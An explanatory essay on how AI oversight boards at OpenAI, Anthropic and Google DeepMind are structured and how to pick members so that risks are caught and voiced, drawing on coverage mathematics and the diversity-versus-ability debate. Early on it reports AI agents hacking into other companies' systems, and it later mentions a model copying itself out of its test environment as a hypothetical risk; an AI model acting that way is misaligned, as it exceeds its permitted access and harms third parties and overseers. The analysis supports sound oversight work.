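# Choosing the Members of AI Oversight Bodies So That Risks Are Noticed and Dissent Is Heard

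## What AI oversight bodies do and where warnings get lost

An AI oversight body is a board, committee or panel that reviews an AI developer's safety decisions. Some of these bodies can only advise, others can block a decision, and at least one acts indirectly by choosing the company's directors. Most of the decisions they review are about whether to release a particular AI model and which safeguards it needs first.

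Developers employ their own safety staff, but a separate body is useful because the people who build a model can miss a problem, or see it and talk themselves out of it. They spend months on the model, tend to share assumptions about how it behaves, and work for a company that earns money by releasing it. The risks are already real. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had both reported that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

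AI oversight bodies have older counterparts, such as the research ethics committees at hospitals and universities that examine proposed studies on human subjects before they start. Most of the evidence on how such groups succeed and fail comes from medicine, finance and science, and from psychology experiments on group discussion. AI oversight bodies are new, and outsiders see little of their work. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, says it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies do not have to disclose much.

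### The main bodies and their formal powers

| Body | What it is | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Internal group drawn from several parts of the company | Recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Independent trust with five seats | Appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors |
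| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council | Internal council | Recommends whether a model should go ahead, and on what conditions |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | Internal council for extreme risks from future, more general AI | Works with the Responsibility and Safety Council on protections |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power in the table. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved the safety concerns. Its present powers come from an agreement made later that year, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general had the power to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms on which he agreed not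 to. Under those terms, the committee can require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

That last condition matters because risk thresholds are set in advance, for dangers that someone has already thought of. A committee that could act only when a model crossed a threshold would have little use for a member who noticed something new.

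The memorandum also places the committee under the nonprofit, outside the company it checks, and provides for a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. When the company's directors make safety decisions, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions won by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

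OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which ranks below the board committee, assesses how risky a model is and which safeguards would suffice, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Stokel-Walker explains that Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. A concern the group raises therefore changes a release only if the chief executive accepts it or the board committee hears of it and steps in.

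Anthropic's trust, by contrast, oversees the company by choosing a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders, who kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, control the choice of the other three directors. The trustees' power works slowly, and they can use it to stop an imminent release only if directors are willing to act. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on such a release. He also called the selection of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

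The entries for Google DeepMind are based on the company's descriptions of its councils from 2024 or earlier. Neither description included a power to overrule management.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Each of these companies designed its own arrangement, and the results have little in common. In autumn 2026 the US government asked for something more uniform. On 29 September President Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

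1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it turns up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

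The fourth layer is an oversight body in the sense used here, and each company that signed has to designate one.

None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding".

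The accord had no dates until officials and companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the White House statement. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

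The wording for the board committee is the weakest because the companies agreed only to aim for a meeting, whereas they did agree to hire an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee could therefore meet on schedule at the end of January without an audit to read.

More bodies may follow, and each will need members. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members, The Straits Times reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

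### The four steps a warning must pass

Formal power is only the end of the story. Before a committee can halt a release over some danger, a person on it has to think of the danger and persuade the rest. For a member's warning to do any good, four things must happen in order:

1. Some member can notice the problem.
2. That member says so.
3. The others take it in.
4. The decision changes.

A failure at any one of them is enough to lose the warning, and each failure looks different. Suppose five parents are planning a school camping trip, and the site they like best floods in spring.

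In the first version of the story, none of the five has ever camped near that river. They compare prices, ask about the toilets and work out the drive. The meeting is friendly and thorough, but it can't bring out a fact that none of them knows. Similarly, an AI committee made up entirely of software engineers might read every page of a test report on a model's answers about viruses and see nothing wrong.

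Now suppose one of the parents grew up in the next village and remembers the field under water. But she is new to the school, the head teacher opened the meeting by praising the site, and two others agreed at once. She assumes somebody has checked and says nothing, so the minutes record that everyone was in favour. Because a doubt like hers cannot help anyone unless she voices it, *dissent* here means only a member's stated disagreement with the view that the rest of the body holds or is moving towards.

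Or she does speak, and asks, "Doesn't that field get wet?" Someone answers that the children will bring boots, and the talk goes back to the price of the coach, which everybody has looked up and has an opinion on. An hour later, none of the others could repeat what she said. She probably feels she raised the issue, but the others did not weigh it or realize there was one.

In the last version, she explains it properly and all four are convinced. But the school has already paid the deposit and sent the letters home, and the person who signs the booking was not at the meeting, so the trip still goes ahead at the river.

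Real cases tend to be murkier than this. Duball relays a New York Times report on OpenAI, according to which staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the concerns went unheeded. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. Here people noticed, and they spoke. The warning failed at the third step or the fourth, and an outsider can hardly tell which: the executives may never have grasped the danger, or they may have grasped it and decided that speed mattered more. The two call for different remedies. Better discussion helps with the first, and only a different decision-maker, or a different rule, helps with the second. (These were employees and not members of an oversight body, so the case is evidence about warnings in AI companies generally.)

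A body can also lose its chance to warn because no one consults it before a decision. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI ethics board. In 2022 the company announced, without consulting the board on the plan, that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Their resignations showed that they had noticed the problem and were willing to object, but the company had already announced the plan.

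Even a body with full legal authority may be unable to make its decisions hold. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety. This was therefore not a case of a lost safety warning, but the reversal still bears on the fourth step.

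### Choosing members singly or as a group

Those who set up an oversight body decide, among other things, how members are appointed, what the company tells them and how they vote. They choose the members first, and that choice can go wrong very early. In 2019 Google closed an outside advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following protests over two of its appointees.

The usual way to fill seats is *individual scoring*. Whoever makes the appointments rates each candidate separately on expertise, judgement, reputation or other qualities, and appoints those with the highest ratings. Most hiring works like this. The method is simple to explain and fairly easy to defend to a disappointed candidate.

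The alternative is to choose a *complementary group*, whose members are picked for what they detect together, so that one catches what the others miss. For example, the four best players at a pub quiz may all be strongest in history, and a team of those four would do badly on sport. A weaker player who follows football would add more than the fourth history expert. Similarly, an AI oversight body with three excellent machine-learning researchers might gain more from adding a career fraud investigator than a fourth researcher.

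The case for the complementary group concerns only the first step. It aims to increase *coverage*, the share of possible problems that at least one member would notice. The second, third and fourth steps together determine the *pass-through probability*, the chance that a concern noticed by one member reaches the body's decision through that member.

So anyone who appoints such a body needs to know whether choosing the members as a group improves the first step and whether it helps or harms the other three.

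Choosing members with different backgrounds could make it harder for warnings to be heard. Members with similar backgrounds tend to notice the same problems, which limits what the group covers, but a person who raises a problem is likely to find that a colleague has spotted it too. When backgrounds differ, the member who notices a problem will more often be the only one who did. She has to speak up alone, perhaps in the vocabulary of a field the others do not know, and they have to believe her without having seen the problem themselves. However, a member known to have been chosen for her knowledge of fraud may find it easier to talk about fraud, and the others may listen more closely when she does. Both effects are plausible, and common sense is not enough to determine which is larger.

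Whether a complementary group acts on more safety problems than a body appointed by individual scoring depends on the size of two effects. The group may notice more problems, but each concern may be less likely to change a decision because members are more often alone with what they have seen. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 problems. The body appointed by individual scoring notices 60 and acts on half of them, or 30. The complementary group notices 80 but acts on only 35% of them, or 28. If it acted on 45%, the total would be 36 and it would be the better choice, even though each warning would still have a poorer chance than in the first body.

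## Choosing members one at a time or as a group

Suppose a new AI model could have any of ten equally likely problems, and five people have applied for the three seats on the body that will review it. Suppose also that whoever makes the appointments knows exactly which problems each applicant would catch, though in practice nobody does.

| Applicant | Problems the applicant would catch | Score alone |
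|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| D | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| E | 1, 9, 10 | 3 |

Individual scoring gives the seats to A, B and C. Together they catch only problems 1 to 6, because A already catches everything B and C do. If D and E, the two weakest applicants, replace B and C, the body catches all ten problems.

Merging the members' lists and removing repeats gives what mathematicians call the union. The group's coverage is the size of the union, either as a count (6 of the 10) or as a share (60%). A problem that three members catch still counts only once.

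Individual ratings don't show how much members' findings overlap. This would do no harm if members missed problems independently of one another, because the three highest scorers would then always make the best group. A misses 40% of the problems, and B and C miss 50% each. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same problem only 10% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the group would cover 90%. But A, B and C all miss the same four problems. They have *correlated errors*, meaning they miss the same problems more often than they would by chance. How much harm individual scoring does depends on how strongly real reviewers' errors are correlated, which can only be determined by measuring it.

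### Why a better score does not solve it

*Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) proves that for any way of scoring candidates in isolation, there is some pool of applicants from which the top scorers make a very poor group. Giving candidates extra marks for rare skills, or for having worked in more than one field, therefore doesn't make it safe to appoint the top scorers.

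The proof uses an artificial set of candidates. For a body with *k* seats, all possible problems are divided into separate fields, each with *k* + 1 problems and *k* + 1 specialists. Each specialist catches every problem in the field except one, and no two specialists miss the same one. With three seats, for example, each field has four problems and four specialists, and each specialist catches three of the problems.

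Three specialists from the same field can cover only the four problems in that field, while three from different fields cover nine. In general, *k* specialists cover *k* + 1 problems if they share a field and *k* × *k* if each comes from a different one.

It remains to show that any score can lead to the bad group. A slightly shortened version of the argument runs like this:

1. Score every specialist in *k* + 1 fields by any method at all.
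2. Find the lowest scorer in each field, and compare those lowest scorers with one another. Say that the biologist has the highest score among them.
3. Every other biologist scores at least as high as she does, and she scores at least as high as the lowest scorer in each of the other fields.
4. Now suppose that the people who actually apply are *k* of the biologists, plus the lowest scorer from each of the other *k* fields.
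5. The *k* highest scores then belong to biologists (if ties go the wrong way), and the appointed body covers *k* + 1 problems. The applicants it turned away would have covered *k* × *k*.

The gap grows with the number of seats. With five seats, a body chosen by individual scores covers 6 problems while the best body covers 25. With ten seats, the figures are 11 and 100. So a body chosen by individual scores is not guaranteed to cover a half, a tenth, or any other fixed fraction of what the best body would cover. Computer scientists say that no score comes within a constant factor of the best.

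This result concerns the worst case. Real applicants do not come in such neat blocks, and a sensible score may do fairly well on an ordinary pool. Someone who knew the whole pool could also give high scores to the right people, but she would then be rating them as a group and using the scores only to record her decision. The proof rules out a score that depends on the candidate alone and works whoever else applies. For example, a bonus for biologists is a good idea if the pool has only one, but not if it has six.

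### When individual scores do work

The same paper has a more encouraging result for tasks where only the best single performance matters, as when several teams each propose a design and the organiser builds one of them. Kleinberg and Raghu found that people can be judged one by one for these tasks, provided that the judge uses the right measure.

Average performance is the wrong basis for choosing members when a group's value depends on its best result. Suppose that steady candidates always produce work worth 1.01, while erratic candidates produce work worth 100 once in a hundred attempts and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Choosing by average performance would select the steady candidates. Ten of them produce a best result of 1.01. Ten erratic candidates have almost a 10% chance of at least one success, so their best result is worth about 9.6 on average. With *k* members, choosing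 by averages can be worse than the best choice by a factor of *k*.

The test that works measures a candidate's "potential", which is the expected value of their best result if they attempted the task *k* times. The steady candidate still scores 1.01, but the erratic one now scores about 9.6. Kleinberg and Raghu proved that the best possible team is always less than 30 times as good as the team with the highest potential scores. A factor of 30 is a weak guarantee for anyone hiring real people, but it holds for teams of any size, and no such bound exists for coverage.

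The two cases differ because overlap between members matters only for coverage. In the contest, each candidate's luck is independent of everyone else's, so a second brilliant but erratic candidate is worth about as much as the first, even if the two have had identical careers. For coverage, a second person with the same list adds nothing. *A Test Score Based Approach to Stochastic Submodular Optimization* (Sekar, Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) extends the positive result to a wide range of team tasks with diminishing returns, using a score based on how a candidate would do in a team of equally skilled copies. This result also requires the assumption that each member's performance is independent of the others'.

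An oversight body mostly faces the coverage task. One member's brilliant insight into how a model might help someone make a virus does not make up for everyone failing to notice that the model can copy itself out of its test environment. The potential test may suit a panel asked to invent one good safeguard, because only one of its ideas needs to be excellent.

### Adding the person who contributes most

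An appointing committee can still fill seats one at a time, as long as it takes the existing members into account in each choice. Seats usually fall vacant at different times, and the committee may want to choose the chair before looking for anyone else.

The relevant measure is a candidate's *marginal contribution*, the coverage they add to that of the members already chosen. It changes as members are added. E would add coverage of three problems to an empty body, two to a body that already has A, and one to a body that has A and D.

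The simplest method is to appoint the candidate with the largest marginal contribution, recalculate the remaining candidates' contributions, and repeat until the seats are full. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it takes the biggest gain available at each step without looking ahead. In the example, it selects A first (6 problems), then D (3 more), then E (the last one), which covers all ten.

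The greedy method can miss the best group. Suppose there are two seats and three applicants. The first applicant catches problems 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second catches 1, 2 and 5, and the third catches 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method picks the first applicant, who catches the most problems, and then either of the others, so the group catches five problems. The second and third applicants together would have caught all six.

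But the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage, where e ≈ 2.718, however the candidates overlap. Suppose the best possible group of *k* people would cover 100 problems and the members appointed so far cover 40. Then the best group covers at least 60 problems that the present members miss, so at least one person in it must cover 60/*k* or more of those. The greedy method picks someone who adds at least that many. Each appointment therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, and after *k* appointments the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best coverage. That maximum gap is 30% for three seats and 33% for five, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of seats grows.

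Sekar and colleagues credit the guarantee to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978) and note that Feige showed in 1998 that it is tight, meaning that no practical method has a better guarantee for large problems. Oversight bodies are small enough to avoid this limit, because a laptop can quickly check all 15,504 ways to choose five people from a shortlist of twenty. The hard part is knowing what each person would catch, so the greedy method is most useful as a habit for interviewers. Even with rough information and no computer, they can ask what a candidate would notice that the present members would miss.

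Choosing members as a group also changes how to replace someone who leaves. If D resigns, a mediocre candidate who catches problems 7 and 8 would restore full coverage. People tend to look for the strongest available person instead, who may well be another B and catch nothing that A and E miss.

### When members may not get their concerns through

So far a problem has counted as caught if one member notices it. Now let *q* be the pass-through probability, the chance that a member who notices a problem gets it through to the decision. Assume for simplicity that *q* is the same for everyone and that each member who notices a problem succeeds or fails independently of the others.

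If one member notices a problem, the body acts on it with probability *q*. If two notice it, the body fails to act only if neither member gets it to act, so the chance of action is 1 − (1 − *q*)². For three it is 1 − (1 − *q*)³. When *q* is 0.5, these chances are 50%, 75% and 87.5%.

Overlap now has some value. In the group A, B and C, all three members notice problems 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two members notice each of problems 1 and 6. In the group A, D and E, two members notice each of problems 1 and 9, and a single member notices each of the other eight. The expected number of problems that each body acts on is:

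- **A, B and C:** 2 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + 4 × [1 − (1 − *q*)³]
- **A, D and E:** 2 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + 8 × *q*

The first terms are identical, so the groups differ only in their second terms. A, B and C have four problems covered by three people each, while A, D and E have eight problems covered by one person each. At *q* = 0.5, the totals are 5.0 for A, B and C and 5.5 for A, D and E. At *q* = 0.3, the individually scored group, A, B and C, is ahead by 3.65 to 3.42. The totals are equal at *q* ≈ 0.38.

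These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the crossing point would move if the lists were different. But in general, choosing members to complement one another helps only if the body considers concerns raised by a single member. If it ignores any concern without a seconder, D can spot problems 7 and 8 at every meeting without changing anything.

Other groups are also possible. A body of A, B and D covers nine problems, five of them covered by two members each.

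| Group | Coverage | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2.67 | 3.65 | 5.00 | 5.89 |
| A, B, D | 9 | 2.60 | 3.75 | 5.75 | 8.00 |
| A, D, E | 10 | 2.32 | 3.42 | 5.50 | 8.32 |

Of all the possible trios, A, B and D (tied with A, C and D) do best when *q* is between 0.25 and about 0.67. Full coverage is best only above that range, and the three top scorers are best only below it. So for a wide range of middle values of *q*, the best group fills the biggest gap and keeps some duplication elsewhere. The greedy method can also find such a group if the committee measures each candidate's contribution by problems acted on instead of problems noticed. Its guarantee still holds, because an extra member who sees a problem still adds less the more members already see it.

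If a body is bad at listening, whoever is responsible for it should probably work on that before changing the membership. At *q* = 0.3, replacing A, B and C with the best possible trio raises the total only from 3.65 to 3.75, whereas keeping the same three people and raising *q* to 0.5 brings it to 5.0.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that *q* is the same whether or not a member is alone with a concern. Suppose *q* is 0.5 for members who share a concern but 0.4 for a member who is alone with it. The total for A, D and E then falls from 5.5 to 4.7, below the 5.0 of A, B and C. A, B and D still have the highest total, 5.35. The experiments on group discussion described later give reason to expect that *q* is lower for lone members.

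### Does diversity trump ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) made the much bolder claim that a group picked at random from a pool of capable people can beat a group of the best people in the same pool. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and the phrase became widely used. NASA and the US Geological Survey cited Page's work, and a brief to the US Supreme Court relied on the result.

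They used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They did not mean race or gender, although they thought the two kinds of difference might be linked. They also warned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation that uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A simulated problem solver searches for a high value using three step lengths between 1 and 12. One with the steps 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one place ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then checks four ahead, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. There are 1,320 possible solvers. In a group, they take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when none of them can improve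 on the current point.

Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by their average result when working alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten averaged 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. The top solvers tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

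Hong and Page's result is less surprising given how close their solvers were in ability. In the single run they describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, about 97% as much, so a random group gives up very little ability. Applicants to an AI oversight body will rarely be so closely matched.

#### The objections

Hong and Page added a mathematical theorem to explain the simulation, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) used a small counterexample to show that the theorem is false as stated. It needs an extra condition, that no two solutions have exactly the same value. Otherwise, solvers can move between equally good solutions without ever improving.

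Thompson's more damaging complaint was that the corrected theorem is trivial. It assumes that no solver working alone always finds the best answer, that the whole pool working together always does, and that extra copies of the same solver add nothing. She illustrated the result with a die whose six faces each stand for a different solver. If you throw the die 50 times, you will almost certainly get at least one copy of each solver, so that group finds the answer. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of the single best solver, and that group sometimes fails. The theorem therefore shows only that six different solvers beat 50 copies of one, which is not a choice employers face.

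She also reran the simulation and got the same result, but disputed that diversity explained it. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should do best. She built groups with the maximum diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the experiment illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have used for decades.

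Page replied in 2015. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the missing condition is easy to supply, and that Page had already supplied one in a 2007 book. Singer, a philosopher, answered the point about randomness in a separate 2019 article. He argued that Thompson's conclusion depends on how one measures diversity, and that on some measures diverse groups clearly beat random ones.

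Grim and colleagues tested this with a measure close to coverage. Hong and Page had compared solvers position by position, so the steps (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) counted as completely different despite containing the same numbers. By that measure, a group can look very diverse and still lack half of the available steps. In the online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim's team built groups that repeated as few step lengths as possible. Those groups beat the random ones at every setting plotted. This is good evidence that Thompson was wrong about randomness. The random groups had done well because, by luck, they held most of the useful steps between them.

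Her criticism of the theorem has held up better. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, set out ten assumptions behind it, including an unlimited supply of clones, and proved a rival theorem, without the clones, in which ability trumps diversity. He argues that the original theorem requires someone who can make progress where the others are stuck, and that "diversity" is a misleading name for this. Such a person has a large marginal contribution. The theorem's application to politics is still debated. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have been too quick to dismiss it as irrelevant to real democracies.

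#### What happens when expertise is real

Another weakness of the simulation matters more for choosing overseers. The values around the ring are completely random, so a solver that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" solvers are the luckiest. But an expert, in the ordinary sense, can be expected to do well on new questions in the same field.

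They therefore made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Some solvers did consistently well across these smoother rings. On the original random rings, Grim and colleagues had confirmed Hong and Page's finding, with the random group beating the top scorers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Once the rings were smooth enough, the group of top scorers won instead, by a tiny but consistent margin (0.760 against 0.756 in one case).

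Other changes helped random groups relative to groups of top scorers. Random groups did better when there were more step lengths to choose from, and when all the members searched from the same point at once and the group took the best result, instead of working as a relay. In tests with three, six and nine members, larger groups favoured random selection and smaller groups favoured top scorers. That last finding is a reason for caution about oversight bodies, which tend to be small; Anthropic's trust, for example, has five seats.

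Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found a simpler reason for the original result, which is that the random group could try almost every possible step. Its ten solvers had three steps each, thirty in total, and only twelve different steps exist. The group had all twelve in nearly half of the cases and was missing more than two in only 13%. No oversight body can cover almost every possibility in this way, because the ways an AI model might go wrong far outnumber the members' specialities.

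When the ring contained a pattern that the right combination of steps could follow to higher values, groups of top scorers generally beat random groups. Their lead was largest when the groups were small and the tasks were simple. Random groups did slightly better when the groups were large and the tasks were complex.

#### What survives

The slogan does not hold as a general rule. These models do not justify appointing an AI oversight body by lottery, or preferring a weaker candidate merely because she is different. Reijula and Kuorikoski point out that a manager who knows which skills would help with a task does better to recruit for those skills than to increase diversity for its own sake. Evidence from real groups does not support a simple rule either. *The Diversity Gap*, a review of how diversity affects the production of knowledge, reports that quantitative studies sometimes find a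 benefit, often find none and occasionally find harm.

The best individuals do not necessarily make the best group, because a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it. Neither Thompson's objections nor the later models refute this more modest claim, and the example of A, B and C proves it without Hong and Page's theorem.

Mixing the two approaches also worked well in the later models. In the supplement, Grim and colleagues tried groups of nine that combined top scorers with random members. When everyone searched at once, every mixed group beat both the group made up entirely of top scorers and the group made up entirely of random members, and those with three or four top scorers did best. When the members worked as a relay on smoother rings, the best groups had more top scorers, about seven or eight, but still included one or two random members. This resembles the success of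 A, B and D in the ten-problem example, but duplication helped there because members might fail to get a concern through, which never happens in the simulations.

That difference limits how much the whole dispute can inform the design of an oversight body. Every simulated solver can tell which of two points is higher, and the group moves to the higher one at once. In the terms used above, *q* is 1. Hong and Page acknowledged that their model leaves out communication, and that people with very different perspectives may have trouble understanding one another's solutions. Duijf notes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off for small groups deliberating over yes-or-no questions, and proposes a model for that case. Whether to release an AI model is such a question. Members may also disagree after seeing the same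 evidence, because one may see a serious flaw where another sees an acceptable risk.

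## Measuring what each reviewer catches and misses

An appointing committee can roughly estimate which problems each applicant for an oversight body would catch by giving all applicants the same cases, with problems planted in them, and recording who finds which. Software engineers have long used such tests to compare ways of checking documents, and AI researchers now run them on AI models.

### Running a planted-problem test

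A case could be the file that members would read before a release, with the test results, the developer's risk assessment and the list of safeguards. Whoever prepares the case adds a known flaw to the file. For example, the evaluators might have switched off the model's web search although customers will have it, or the company might have measured a filter's success on the same prompts it used to build the filter.

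Each candidate reads the file and writes down every concern before talking to anyone. Graders who do not know who wrote each list then match the concerns to the planted flaws and record in a table which flaws each candidate caught and missed.

Some cases should contain no planted flaw, because otherwise a candidate who objected to everything would get full marks. The test then gives each candidate a *hit rate*, which is how often she objects when there is a flaw, and a *false-alarm rate*, which is how often she objects when there is none.

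Suppose the current members of an oversight body take a test with 20 planted problems and together catch 12. Two applicants for an empty seat, F and G, take the same test.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Planted problems caught, out of 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Caught among the 8 that the present members miss | 2 | 5 |
| Missed by both the candidate and the present members | 6 | 3 |
| The same figure if their misses were unrelated | 2.4 | 4.4 |
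| False alarms on 10 clean cases | 1 | 2 |

If candidates were scored individually, F would get the seat. But G catches five problems that the current members miss and F catches two, so appointing G would raise the body's coverage from 12 problems to 17.

The fourth row can be used to check for correlated errors. The present members miss 40% of the problems and F misses 30%, so if their misses were unrelated, we would expect both to miss 12% of the 20 problems, or 2.4. In fact, they miss six of the same problems. G misses more problems than F does, but mostly ones that a present member already catches. If the committee has several seats to fill, it could apply the greedy method to the table.

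### How many problems the test needs

The case for G rests on only eight problems, which is too few. If F and G each had a 50% chance of catching each problem of that kind, luck would put one of them ahead by three or more in about a fifth of tests. If the test had 80 planted problems and the present members missed 32, the same proportional gap would be 12 problems. Luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 250 tests.

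Hit rates stabilize sooner, since every planted problem counts towards them. Even so, a candidate who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true hit rate from about 39% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval). For a candidate who catches 60 out of 100, the range is about 50% to 69%.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, found that 20 to 30 yes-or-no decisions were enough to pick out the more accurate doctors and forecasters. Finding a reviewer who fills a particular gap takes several times as many cases, because only the cases in that gap show whether the reviewer can fill it.

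In the NASA experiment described below, reviewers had about two hours for a document with fewer than 30 planted defects, so a test with a hundred defects would take roughly a working day. That seems fair to ask of someone who may sit on a body for years, though a busy professor might well refuse.

If a committee uses the table to compare every possible group from a long shortlist, the group with the best coverage will probably have been lucky on those particular cases. The committee can avoid being misled by choosing the group on half of the cases and measuring its coverage on the other half.

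Even a well-run test predicts later performance only moderately. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) cites two earlier studies in which the same people looked for faults in two different computer systems. The number of faults each person found in the first system had a correlation of 0.57 with the number they found in the second, so the first result accounted for about a third of the variation in the second.

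A planted-problem test contains only problems that its writer thought of. If the writer and the candidates share a blind spot, the candidates can all score well despite it. Medical researchers partly avoid this by using old cases in which later examinations settled whether the patient had cancer. An AI oversight body could do something similar with past releases whose problems became known afterwards, if it can find candidates who haven't already heard about those problems.

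### Telling reviewers to look for different things

A body that cannot choose its members can still give them different jobs. In software, this is called perspective-based reading. The Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading data analysis* (2015) calls the NASA experiment probably the most widely cited work on it.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues recruited professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 for a pilot in 1994 and 14 for a second run in 1995. The developers checked requirements documents, which set out what a program has to do, for planted defects. The documents for two ordinary systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, had 29 and 27 defects, and two documents for NASA flight software had 15 each.

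On the first day, all the developers used NASA's usual method. Two days later, the researchers taught each developer one of three perspectives and handed out new documents. A "tester" had to write a test for every requirement, which makes a vague requirement hard to overlook. A "designer" had to sketch a design, and a "user" had to draft a manual.

The developers worked alone. Basili and colleagues then combined their lists into every possible team of three and calculated each team's coverage.

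| Run and documents | Coverage, usual method | Coverage, three perspectives | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, ordinary systems | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| 1995, ordinary systems | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Here *p* is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the reading method made no difference. By that standard the 1995 gains are convincing, but there was no gain on the NASA documents in 1994. However, the developers had complained that those documents were too long, and the researchers shortened them for the second run.

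It is less clear that the gains came from complementary reading. On the ordinary systems in 1995, the average individual also found more of the defects, rising from 24.6% to 32.1%. Three people whose misses were unrelated would together catch about 57% of the defects at the lower rate and 69% at the higher one. Better individual reading could therefore explain around 12 points of the 14-point gain, leaving two or three points for reduced overlap. Practice may also have helped, since everybody used the new method second.

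In a later comparison, however, simulated teams of three caught more when every member used an ordinary checklist than when they used perspective-based reading. Individuals caught about as much with either method, 69% with perspective-based reading and 70% with the checklist. Giving reviewers different instructions therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage than giving them all the same good instructions.

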